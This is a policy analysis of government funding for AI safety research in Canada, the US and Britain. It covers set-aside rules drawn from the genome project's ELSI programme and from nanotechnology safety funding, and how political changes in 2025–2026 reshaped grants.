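In April 2024 the Prime Minister of Canada announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million (2.1 per cent) for the new safety institute. Another C$2 billion was for computing, mainly to give Canadian researchers and companies access to powerful machines. Without the computing money, the institute's share was 12.3 per cent of about C$405 million.

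Neither figure is a share of research spending. The C$405 million included C$200 million for start-ups and the use of AI in industries such as farming, C$100 million to help smaller companies develop AI products, and C$50 million to retrain workers. It also included C$5.1 million to enforce a proposed AI law that lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The institute's C$50 million isn't all for research grants either, since CIFAR's agreement is worth C$27 million, which is 1.1 per cent of the full package, or 6.7 per cent excluding the money for computers.

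CIFAR's funding for AI safety research can be compared with Canada's wider funding for AI research, though the periods don't match. Canada's three main research councils had awarded C$936.8 million for AI research since the 2017–18 financial year, or roughly C$134 million a year. CIFAR's funding averages about C$6 million a year over the life of its agreement. If the councils kept spending at the same rate, CIFAR's programme would make up a little over 4 per cent of the combined total. This is probably the fairest of the Canadian figures for grants, but it leaves out any safety research the councils fund.

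The C$4.4 million that CIFAR had awarded by March 2026 should be compared with what Canada had awarded from the whole package by the same date. That total could be much less than the C$2.4 billion announced, so dividing by C$2.4 billion, which gives 0.2 per cent, could understate the share.

The 2024 figures are also out of date. Canada has since promised another C$50 million to the institute and C$150 million to LawZero. Together, these promises are four times the institute's original budget, so the safety share may well have risen. Calculating the new share would require an updated total for AI in general, counted the same way as the new promises.

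### The United States: no budget line for safety

The US government publishes better figures for AI research than most governments do. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives each agency's AI budget, counting both projects that are mainly about AI and the AI-related part of other computing research. The total was $3.9 billion for the 2024 financial year and an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. The president requested $2.8 billion for 2026, but the final amount may be higher because Congress often provides more than a president requests.

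The council describes research on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and secure as one of the government's priorities, but does not list a budget for it. An outsider has to estimate total safety spending by adding up individual programmes, and will inevitably miss some. Part of DARPA's $322 million AI budget for 2024 went to assurance, but the table does not show how much.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was due to cost taxpayers $7.5 million a year, excluding the quarter of its funding that came from Open Philanthropy. That is about 0.2 per cent of federal spending on AI research in 2024. Even if other agencies had together spent ten times as much on similar work, the share would have been about 2 per cent.

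The programme's share of NSF's AI spending depends on which official figure one uses. For 2024, the council's tables list $825 million for AI at NSF, including AI work within other areas of computing, while NSF itself reported $636 million. The programme accounts for 0.9 per cent of the first figure and 1.2 per cent of the second. For 2026, the council's figure is the lower one, at $517 million compared with $655 million in NSF's request. The two counts evidently use different rules for what counts as AI, so switching from one to the other could by itself increase the safety share.

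The standards agency NIST provides the clearest comparison for 2026. Congress gave it $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a letter from House members (2026). However, CAISI could receive less than $10 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending bill as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but "up to" $10 million for the center.

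CAISI's $10 million is about 0.4 per cent of the $2.8 billion request, and NIST's $55 million is 2 per cent. Both percentages are probably too high, because the $10 million and $55 million are amounts Congress approved, while the $2.8 billion is a request that Congress may have exceeded. The White House wants to expand CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*. The document justifies the increase by the need for faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors, so some of the extra money may do little for safety.

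### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a much larger programme focused on AI capability. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by giving researchers powerful AI, computers and data. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, including computing and access to their models.

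The Department of Energy's individual Genesis Mission awards are large by the standards of AI safety. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 12 awards announced in October 2026, worth $159 million in total, for projects that include a simulation of a fusion device and software for designing enzymes. The average award is just over $13 million, nearly nine times the maximum for an AI Forge project.

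The biggest of the first projects is a $60 million, three-year effort to use AI in nuclear energy. It costs three times as much as the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The project is meant to help deliver nuclear facilities "faster and safer". This refers to the safety of nuclear plants, though someone searching federal announcements for the word "safer" might count it as AI safety.

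Adding the $5 billion to the federal AI total would count some of the money twice, because the same agencies already report their AI research to the National Science and Technology Council. Some of the money also isn't new. Most of it comes from the Energy Department's regular budget, including work that its Office of Science was already paying for, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The worry is understandable, since overall federal funding for science is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

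Here too, promised funding far exceeds what is paid. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Energy Department in 2027. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, and a Senate draft from November instead allows up to $467.8 million for Genesis work. When the department chose its first 278 Genesis projects in July 2026, it said that selection "is not a commitment" to provide funding and that it could still withdraw for any reason (the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026)). A fair comparison with NSF's signed safety grants would exclude projects still under negotiation.

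The American figures are also hard to compare with Canada's because the two countries count computing differently. In the 2026 request, the council counted only $153 million of the $1.43 billion for US supercomputers as AI. If Canada had counted the same proportion of its C$2 billion for computing, the institute's share would have been about 8 per cent.

### Estimates based on research papers

The best-known estimates of safety's share of AI research are based on numbers of papers rather than spending. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to identify safety research in a large database of scientific articles, and found that it made up about 2 per cent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, puts the share at 1 to 3 per cent. It proposes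 that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

The share is much higher in a narrower sample. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers, which made up 12.5 per cent of the 9,439 generative AI papers from the same companies and universities. Those organisations do an unusual amount of safety research, and the total excludes the many AI papers on subjects such as medical imaging or crop yields. The Georgetown estimate is therefore a better guide to AI research as a whole, though the higher figure is more useful for organisations that build or closely study generative models.

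Counting papers avoids the gap between announced and spent money, but it gives every paper equal weight. A mathematical proof may take a student a few months, while an experiment on a large model can cost millions of pounds in computing. Paper counts also leave out work that companies keep secret, which could include their best safety methods and their most valuable ways of making models more capable.

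### Public money beside company money

Public spending on AI is small compared with private investment. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, about 28 times the federal government's AI research budget that year. In Canada, AI companies raised over C$8.6 billion of venture capital in 2022, more than three times the government's whole 2024 package. Private investment pays for sales staff and offices as well as research, so these ratios exaggerate the difference in research spending. But even if the US government had spent its entire 2024 AI research budget on safety, that would have equalled less than 4 per cent of private investment.

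Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Even a published percentage would be hard to interpret, because much of the work that makes products safer, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably, also makes them more useful. It is therefore unclear whether governments or companies devote a larger share of their AI spending to safety, although companies could easily spend more in total even if their share were much smaller.

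### Does a small share show neglect?

A low safety share shows what a government prioritizes, but it is weak evidence that safety research lacks money, because the share can change while the research stays the same. If Canada had never announced its C$2 billion for computers, the institute's share would have been six times as high with no additional safety researchers. Cutting federal AI research from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion, as the White House proposed for 2026, would raise the share of an unchanged safety budget by almost half.

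Some general spending also helps safety researchers, who need computers too. If they used 2 per cent of Canada's new computing capacity, their share would be worth C$40 million, more than CIFAR's entire programme. Progress in capabilities can also reduce the cost of safety research, as ARIA expected when it cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award. But only some improvements help in this way. Models that are better at writing proofs are useful for checking software, while better planning of cyberattacks mostly creates more work for safety researchers.

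The cost of making AI safe does not have to grow in line with AI budgets. A method for detecting deception may cost the same to invent whether a country has one large data centre or ten, and once it exists everyone can use it. Other costs do grow, because each new model needs its own tests and more capable systems create risks that older research didn't cover. The need for safety research therefore probably depends more on how capable and widely used AI is than on any one government's AI budget. This makes low public spending on safety more worrying in some ways, since companies can increase the risks quickly even while public AI budgets are falling.

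Good proposals that go unfunded are better evidence of neglect. In the EU's competition on assessing general-purpose AI, for example, some unfunded proposals scored almost as well as the two winners.

Governments could also estimate the cost of specific research. DARPA's first agenda for AI Forge has 15 challenges. Giving three teams the maximum award for each challenge would cost $67.5 million, excluding computing costs, or 2.4 per cent of the 2026 federal AI request. One-year projects are unlikely to solve problems this hard, so the real cost could be many times higher. But such an estimate is at least based on the work that needs doing, so it would not change if the Energy Department bought another supercomputer.

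## Reserving a fixed share for safety and ethics in earlier science programmes

A government could avoid yearly arguments over AI safety spending with a set-aside, which reserves a fixed percentage of a larger science budget for safety, ethics or social questions. The best-known example comes from the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA from 1990 to 2003. American nanotechnology agencies reached a similar share for safety research without a rule requiring it, so the two programmes are useful to compare.

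### What a set-aside does

Suppose an AI research programme must spend at least 5 per cent of its £100 million annual budget on safety. If the budget falls to £80 million, the managers may want to cancel the safety grants to protect their main projects, but the rule still guarantees £4 million for safety. Researchers can plan around that minimum, and their supporters don't have to win the argument for safety funding again every year.

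The rule governs how managers label spending and may have little effect on the research itself. If the programme already spends £2 million on safety and £3 million on making its models more accurate, managers can reach 5 per cent by labelling all of it safety. A set-aside can also isolate the researchers it funds. Once safety researchers have their own budget, reviewers and conferences, the main programme's managers may feel that they have dealt with safety and need not listen to them.

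### The Human Genome Project's 5 per cent

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and was the first director of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the set-aside in October 1988, in answer to a reporter's question at a press conference. The money would fund research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Eugenics had led to forced sterilisation in the United States and helped to inspire the Holocaust, and people might now lose a job or health insurance because of a genetic test. Even so, the programme's director later recalled that it began "almost as an afterthought" (NHGRI, 2014).

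The NIH genome centre initially reserved 3 per cent of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications, and raised the share to 5 per cent in 1991. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the Department of Energy, the other American funder of the Human Genome Project, had no set-aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then reserved 3 per cent. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum for the NIH. The Energy Department eventually closed its programme, while the NIH programme still exists more than 20 years after the project ended. This suggests that a share required by law lasts longer than a voluntary one, although two agencies are a small sample and the Energy Department had less reason to stay in human genetics.

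The NIH programme spent $1.57 million in 1990. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives its 2023 spending as $23.53 million. By the end of the 1999 financial year, the two agencies had together spent more than $76 million. If NIH spending rose steadily between the years with published figures, its total by 2023 was roughly $450 million, without adjusting for inflation.

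The legal minimum of 5 per cent has in practice become the target. From 2018 to 2021, ELSI funding stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent of the genome institute's extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers. The set-aside kept funding from falling below the minimum but seems to have given the institute little reason to go much higher.

### What the ELSI money produced

Before the programme began, policymakers had almost no research to draw on about the social effects of a new technology. ELSI grants have since produced thousands of articles and books and trained several generations of specialists. In 2020 about two-thirds of the money went to projects that researchers had proposed themselves, and 18 per cent paid for training.

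The research also influenced American law. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, though it doesn't cover life insurance. Dolan and colleagues count it among the programme's concrete results. They also describe a case in which the programme's influence is easier to trace. In 1992 an ELSI task force sent its recommendations on genetics and insurance to the White House team working on health reform. The reform bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as an existing illness when the person had no symptoms. ELSI findings later contributed to an official report that became evidence in the Supreme Court case against the gene-patenting company Myriad Genetics.

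This account comes from people inside the field, including Dolan, who works at a centre that the genome institute funds to support ELSI research. Many patient groups and politicians also campaigned against genetic discrimination, and nobody can say whether or when the 2008 act would have passed without the programme. But the research cost so little compared with the genome project that even a modest part in these changes would be a good return.

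### Advice without power

Watson may never have wanted the programme to have much power. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of it, "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews resigned from the group in protest, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but the first remark supports the same interpretation.

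The working group, made up mainly of outside experts, helped to steer the grants and developed policy proposals on privacy and insurance. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Andrews left that February, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public statements. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced her, wanted the group to be independent. He called it absurd to spend 95 per cent on sequencing and 5 per cent on the social consequences, and suggested an equal split. Collins conceded that he had set limits, arguing that the group was not a free-standing commission.

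An outside review in December 1996 found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. It recommended moving policy work to a new committee under the health secretary, and the group's remaining members resigned. Later ELSI advisory groups dealt mainly with grants. In 2005 one of them concluded that a grant programme inside the government could not legally present policy recommendations to Congress.

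Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these events. Collins may have used the review to get rid of an inconvenient group, or the review may have moved the group's work to committees better placed to make policy, such as one on genetic testing created in 1998. Under either reading, ELSI researchers could not make the project's scientists change or delay anything.

Their independence was also in doubt, because they depended on the institute whose science they were supposed to examine. A review presented in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies among the grants. Dolan and colleagues suggest that the institute may favour research that helps to bring genetics into medical practice over research that questions whether it should. They would prefer agencies outside NIH to make national science policy, and want funders to decide in advance who is responsible for turning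 research into policy.

### Nanotechnology: a share without a rule

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. Some of these materials have scarred the lungs of laboratory animals. The initiative has no research budget of its own, and the law behind it sets no minimum for environmental, health and safety research. Each agency decides what to spend and reports how much went to projects mainly about such risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, collected these figures in *Nanotechnology* (2012).

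| Financial year | Reported safety funding, in 2010 dollars | Share of all nanotechnology funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $43.3 million | 3% |
| 2007 | $53.5 million | 3% |
| 2008 | $71.9 million | 4% |
| 2009 | $76.6 million | 4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | 5% |

The auditors examined 236 projects that seven agencies had counted as safety research in 2010. For 43 of them, worth about $15 million, it was unclear whether risk was the main subject. Some used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect germs, which may benefit health but isn't research on the dangers of nanotechnology. Others tested new drugs without making clear whether the aim was to test safety or effectiveness. NSF, which funded 20 of the 43 projects, told the auditors that it counted anything with some relevance to safety. Without these 43 projects, the 2010 share falls from 4.7 per cent to just under 4 per cent.

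An earlier audit had found the same problem. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, it found that about 20 per cent of the money reported for 2006 did not belong in the total. The auditors questioned 22 of 119 projects, or 18 per cent, and recommended clearer guidance on what to count. GAO now lists that recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented". The proportion of doubtful projects in 2010 was again 18 per cent.

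Even after corrections to the figures, spending on safety research seems to have roughly doubled between 2006 and 2010 without a set-aside, at a time when Congress and outside scientists were paying close attention. The Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which appeared in the figures only from 2009, reported $7.8 million in 2010. Removing that sum and the doubtful projects leaves at least $67 million for 2010, compared with about $35 million in 2006 after a similar correction.

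The National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that carries out studies for the government, provided much of that attention. The law requires it to review the initiative every three years. In December 2008 it also published a review of the agencies' safety plan, which it found lacked clear goals and a way to measure progress. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009) acknowledged "substantial and important recommendations", and the agencies issued a new plan in 2011. In its own research strategy, published in 2012, the council called for separate management and budgets for promoting nanotechnology and for studying its risks, because the same officials were responsible for both.

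GAO found that the 2011 plan still had no cost estimates, targets or deadlines, so nobody could tell whether 5 per cent was too little or too much. The agencies kept the plan, and 12 years after its publication the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies’ Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* (2023) was background material for another review of it.

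### Smaller set-asides

Other countries copied the genome project's approach. In 2001 the Dutch government gave €189 million to genomics and reserved 4 per cent, or about €7.6 million, for its ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal aspects. By 2004 the share was 5 per cent, divided between projects that researchers proposed and a national centre that housed about 50 projects. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology reserved between 2 and 5 per cent, a range that lets managers cut the money by more than half without breaking the rule.

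The US BRAIN Initiative, a large brain research programme, has no legal minimum for spending on neuroethics, which covers questions such as who may use data from a brain implant. NIH has funded this work through separate calls. NIH managers can expand it quickly if a new technology raises concerns, but they can also reduce it without asking Congress.

Set-asides are easiest to enforce when they depend on who receives the money, because an auditor can quickly check facts such as a company's size. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NASA to keep awarding at least 3.2 per cent of its outside research budget to small businesses even though the law requiring this had lapsed. The HBCU AI Research Leadership Act, a bill from March 2026, would similarly reserve 10 per cent of National AI Research Institutes funding for historically Black colleges and their partners. A share for AI safety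 would be harder to enforce because an auditor would have to judge what each project is about.

### Proposals for AI

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for a one-third share for safety and ethics. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, or half the budget, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*. The 2024 proposal covers interpretability, honesty, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The proposed funding methods include grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

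A third of the $2.8 billion that the White House requested for AI research in 2026 would be about $930 million. At the average size of NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, that would pay for about 940 grants a year, compared with 11 in 2023. ELSI began with less than $2 million and had decades to train its researchers. AI safety research has more good applicants than current funding can support, but probably not enough to absorb such an increase quickly.

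Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, proposes a much smaller share of a much larger budget. He wants 11 countries with AI safety or security institutes to put 1 per cent of all their public research spending into a Global Alignment Fund. Their combined GDP is about $60 trillion. If 3 per cent of that goes to research and governments fund a fifth of the research, public research spending is $360 billion a year, and 1 per cent is $3.6 billion. Fox puts current global spending on alignment, including by companies, at less than $400 million a year, so the fund would increase it almost tenfold. He leaves open whether the fund would run a central laboratory, give grants or offer companies tax credits.

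The bill in Congress closest to a safety set-aside would reserve computing instead of money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models. As introduced, the bill would require a "significant percentage" of the computing to go to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness. Those projects would also get priority whenever demand exceeded supply.

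The House science committee approved an amended version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB2385*), and senators from both parties have introduced their own version (Office of Senator Young, 2026). The reserved share would be small in cash terms. The House's 2026 spending bill included $30 million for the whole resource, MacKenzie reported (*Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*), so even a third would be $10 million, plus any computing that companies donated.

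Other recent bills promote safety research without reserving a share of funding for it. An amendment submitted by Senator Brian Schatz in July 2025 would have required DARPA to start research on hidden behaviour in AI models and on how to look inside them, without specifying a sum (Congressional Record, 2025). A House bill from December 2025 would have the National Academy of Sciences run a grant programme for safe AI, and the summary in BillTrack50's *HR6402* includes no fixed percentage.

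A constant percentage may also be badly timed, because a flat 5 per cent every year would rule out concentrating the effort early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing between research, safety and customers during a period of very rapid progress. In the model, moving computing from customer services to safety early in that period achieves nearly all the benefit of more complicated rules. The result applies to a company with customers, not to a grant fund, and depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with the share of computing rather than the amount.

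### Who would classify, check and act

The earlier programmes had problems over what counted towards the reserved share, who checked this and whether anyone had to respond to the findings. The AI proposals leave many of the same questions unanswered.

| Scheme | Share | Who decides what counts | Who checks | Who must act on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI at NIH | At least 5% | The genome institute | Advisers and occasional outside reviews | Nobody |
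| Nanotechnology safety | No minimum, 3–5% reported | Each agency | GAO and the National Research Council | Nobody |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third | Not specified | Not specified | Regulators, under separate proposals |
| Global Alignment Fund | 1% of all public research | Presumably the fund | Not specified | Not specified |
| CREATE AI Act, as introduced | A "significant percentage" of computing | An NSF office and a non-government operator | The same office, with periodic independent assessments | Nobody |

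Classification would be harder for AI safety than it was for ELSI. A study of insurance law was easy to distinguish from DNA sequencing, but much AI safety work overlaps with product development. Nanotechnology agencies had a similar problem with drug research, and almost a fifth of their projects were doubtful cases even though they had no quota to meet. A funder that now spends 2 per cent on safety would find it far easier to meet a quota of a third by relabelling existing work than by building a new field. A lower share that rose over several years, as ELSI's did, would reduce the temptation to relabel.

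Under the CREATE AI Act, managers would hardly need to relabel projects. The bill's list of favoured subjects ends with any topic showing that a project is "in the public interest", which could include using AI to detect cancer or forecast floods. The managers could therefore reserve half the computing without supporting any AI safety projects. The bill also doesn't define "significant". It requires audits, but these would examine whether research on the system raises problems of privacy, ethics or safety, not whether the managers had counted the research correctly.

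Fox's fund would avoid part of this problem because a separate body with one purpose has no other programmes to relabel. It could still define alignment too loosely, especially if it gave companies tax credits for work they would have done anyway. Any of these schemes would be more credible if outsiders regularly checked a random sample of projects, as GAO did for nanotechnology, and the funder had to correct any errors they found in its figures. Without that duty, an audit may change little because the funder can ignore it, as happened with GAO's recommendation.

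Lack of power would matter less for some AI research than it did for ELSI. If a grant produces a better way to detect deception in AI models, a developer can start using it without a new law. But if researchers find that a particular system is too dangerous to release, a larger grant budget won't stop the release. Bengio and colleagues also call for regulators who could halt development, and the EU's AI Office already pays for tests it can use to enforce the AI Act.

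The Schatz amendment had a weaker version of this link. It would have required DARPA to report its findings to Congress within a year, but the recommendations only had to cover further research. A set-aside could go further by requiring the agency that runs the main AI programme to respond publicly to each major safety finding within a fixed time and explain any decision not to act on it. ELSI's working group had no right to such a response when Collins vetoed its book.

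## How changes of government affect safety funding

The genome institute's 5 per cent minimum has outlasted several presidents, partly because Congress put it into law. AI safety research has no such minimum in the United States or Britain, and both countries have changed government since 2023. Both new governments still support research on the dangers of advanced AI, but have turned away from work on bias and, in the United States, misinformation.

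### Five ways politics can reach a grant

A government that wants to change what researchers study can cut an agency's appropriation, cancel awards, close a call for proposals, rename the funding body, or change which research qualifies for grants.

| Change | How fast it acts | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller appropriation | After months of debate, usually for a whole financial year | Congress in the US, but hardly anyone in Britain if the government has a majority |
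| Cancelled award | Within days | A court, if someone sues |
| Closed call | Immediately | Almost nobody, unless a law requires the programme |
| Renamed body | Within days or weeks | The legislature, if the name is in a law |
| Changed definition | Immediately for agency policy, often years for a law | A court for some policies, the legislature for laws |

Closing a call for proposals is the hardest change to fight because would-be applicants, unlike researchers who lose a grant, have no signed agreement or sum of money to point to. Researchers who had hoped to apply for a third round of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, for example, had lost nothing that a court was likely to recognise. Calls can also disappear in a reorganisation. In September 2026 NSF's acting head announced that the agency was consolidating its funding opportunities (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New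 Golden Age of Science*), which may leave less room for programmes on narrow subjects such as AI safety.

An agency can also leave part of its appropriation unspent. This affects applicants much as a budget cut would, but it does not require a legislative vote.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed NIST to write guidance on testing advanced models. Days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This had little direct effect on university grants, because NSF had opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant program eight months before Biden signed the order and paid for it from its ordinary budget.

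The institute was more exposed because no law required it to exist. In March 2025 NIST removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its agreement with outside research partners, and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These changes took less than five months and needed no vote in Congress. But CAISI kept testing advanced models, and Congress later allowed it up to $10 million for 2026.

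### Cancelled grants at NSF

NSF's grant cancellations affected researchers much more directly. On 18 April 2025 the agency announced that its grants should not favour some groups over others. It would also stop funding research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025).

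NSF ended about 430 grants within days. They included projects on deepfake detection, election security and the protection of computer-controlled machinery (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*). The machinery work is the closest of these to AI safety in the narrow sense. Most of the cuts were in other fields. By 21 May, NSF's list of terminated grants included 800 in science education and nearly 300 in the social sciences (AERA, *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*).

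Researchers could not easily predict which projects were at risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant on AI literacy more than a year early, with no official explanation. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025) that it was the one she had thought "totally safe". Another cancelled project examined how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information (IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*).

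Courts protected some grants but not others. In June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate some awards. In September another judge refused to stop the cancellation of more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion while a lawsuit continued (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn*). Getting a grant back therefore depended partly on which lawsuit covered it. Even a successful case could come too late to keep the lead researcher, and NSF's *Updates on priorities* includes guidance for universities where that person left before the award was reinstated.

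### Money that Congress approved and NSF did not award

The White House requested about $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, less than half of what the agency had been receiving. Congress provided $8.75 billion instead. For 2027, the White House requested $3.96 billion. The House spending bill would provide $7 billion and the Senate's draft about $8.83 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Neither figure is final, and a stopgap law funds the agency until 11 December 2026. NIST did slightly better than NSF in 2026, with a small increase over the year before (Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*).

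Researchers have received much less than Congress appropriated. NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). By mid-September the agency had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, 2026). The computing directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had made 474 awards by early July, 43 per cent below its average of 838 for that point in the year.

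The money may not be permanently lost. The American Institute of Physics cites a report in *Nature* that the White House was holding $1 billion for Grand Research Challenges, a project meant to support AI among other fields. NSF can also spend its 2026 appropriation until September 2027, though it normally commits the money in the first year (Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*). An AI safety team might eventually benefit, but it can't hire anyone based on that possibility.

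Congress had tried to prevent such shifts by instructing NSF, in a report accompanying the 2026 spending law, not to cut any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level. COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences, welcomed this as an important development (*FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). By December 2026 all six of the older research directorates, including computing, had been cut by more than this. Together they had lost $860 million, or 16 per cent, even though NSF's total research account was the same size as in 2024 (Widder (2026), in *IMHO*). The newer technology directorate, whose head has championed AI Forge, had grown by 46 per cent. AI safety researchers may therefore have had a better chance of funding from a defence-linked programme, but a worse one in ordinary computing research.

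### Which topics survived, and under what names

In July 2025, three months after the first NSF cancellations, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In it, the administration promised a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which became AI Forge, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. The administration therefore still supported some safety research, but it changed which topics it included.

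| Topic | Common label before 2025 | Treatment by the US government since |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons | AI safety | CAISI tests for it as a national security risk |
| How a model reaches its answers | Explainable or trustworthy AI | Funded as "interpretability" |
| Systems that act against their makers' intentions | Alignment or AI safety | Funded as "control" |
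| Attacks on AI models | Adversarial machine learning | Funded as "adversarial robustness" |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Fairness or responsible AI | Dropped from CAISI's agreement with its partners, and some NSF grants cancelled |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Trustworthy information | Some NSF grants cancelled, new ones restricted |

The label "AI" seems to offer some protection. NSF's social science directorate, which the White House wants to close, had made only 84 new awards by August 2026, about 11 per cent of its usual number. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, adds that most were in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none were in economics or political science. An economist who studies how competition affects AI companies' safety spending might therefore do better to present the work as AI research.

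Most recently, on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House (2026), *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*). NIST updated its AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, and the page still lists testing, evaluation and standards among the agency's tasks. By mid-October, NASA's head was pressing staff to make the changes faster (Dinner (2026), *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). On NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, the link "Find funding in SI" still runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

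So far the order has changed the terminology but not which research is eligible for funding. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing laws, contracts and grants stay as they are, and that the new term covers everything the old one did. But the president's science adviser must also propose a new legal definition, a slower step that would need an act of Congress and could matter far more. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. A definition that kept the present scope would change almost nothing, but if a future law took the term literally and covered only systems that outperform people at most tasks, a grant for work on a delivery robot's vision software might no longer qualify.

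### Britain: from safety to security

Britain's public funding for frontier AI safety began under the Conservatives. In April 2023 they announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In May 2024 they promised £8.5 million for research grants on systemic AI safety. Labour won the general election six weeks later, kept the institute and opened the first round of those grants in October.

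Computing projects did worse than the institute. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of spending that the Conservatives had promised, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for computers that academic AI researchers could use. Ministers argued that the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting aside the money. Labour then promised up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh machine in June 2025, so that project was delayed by about ten months rather than cancelled. The institute was harder to abandon than an announced project with no budget or staff, because it was much cheaper, already had staff, and had agreements with AI companies that a new government would have found slow to replace.

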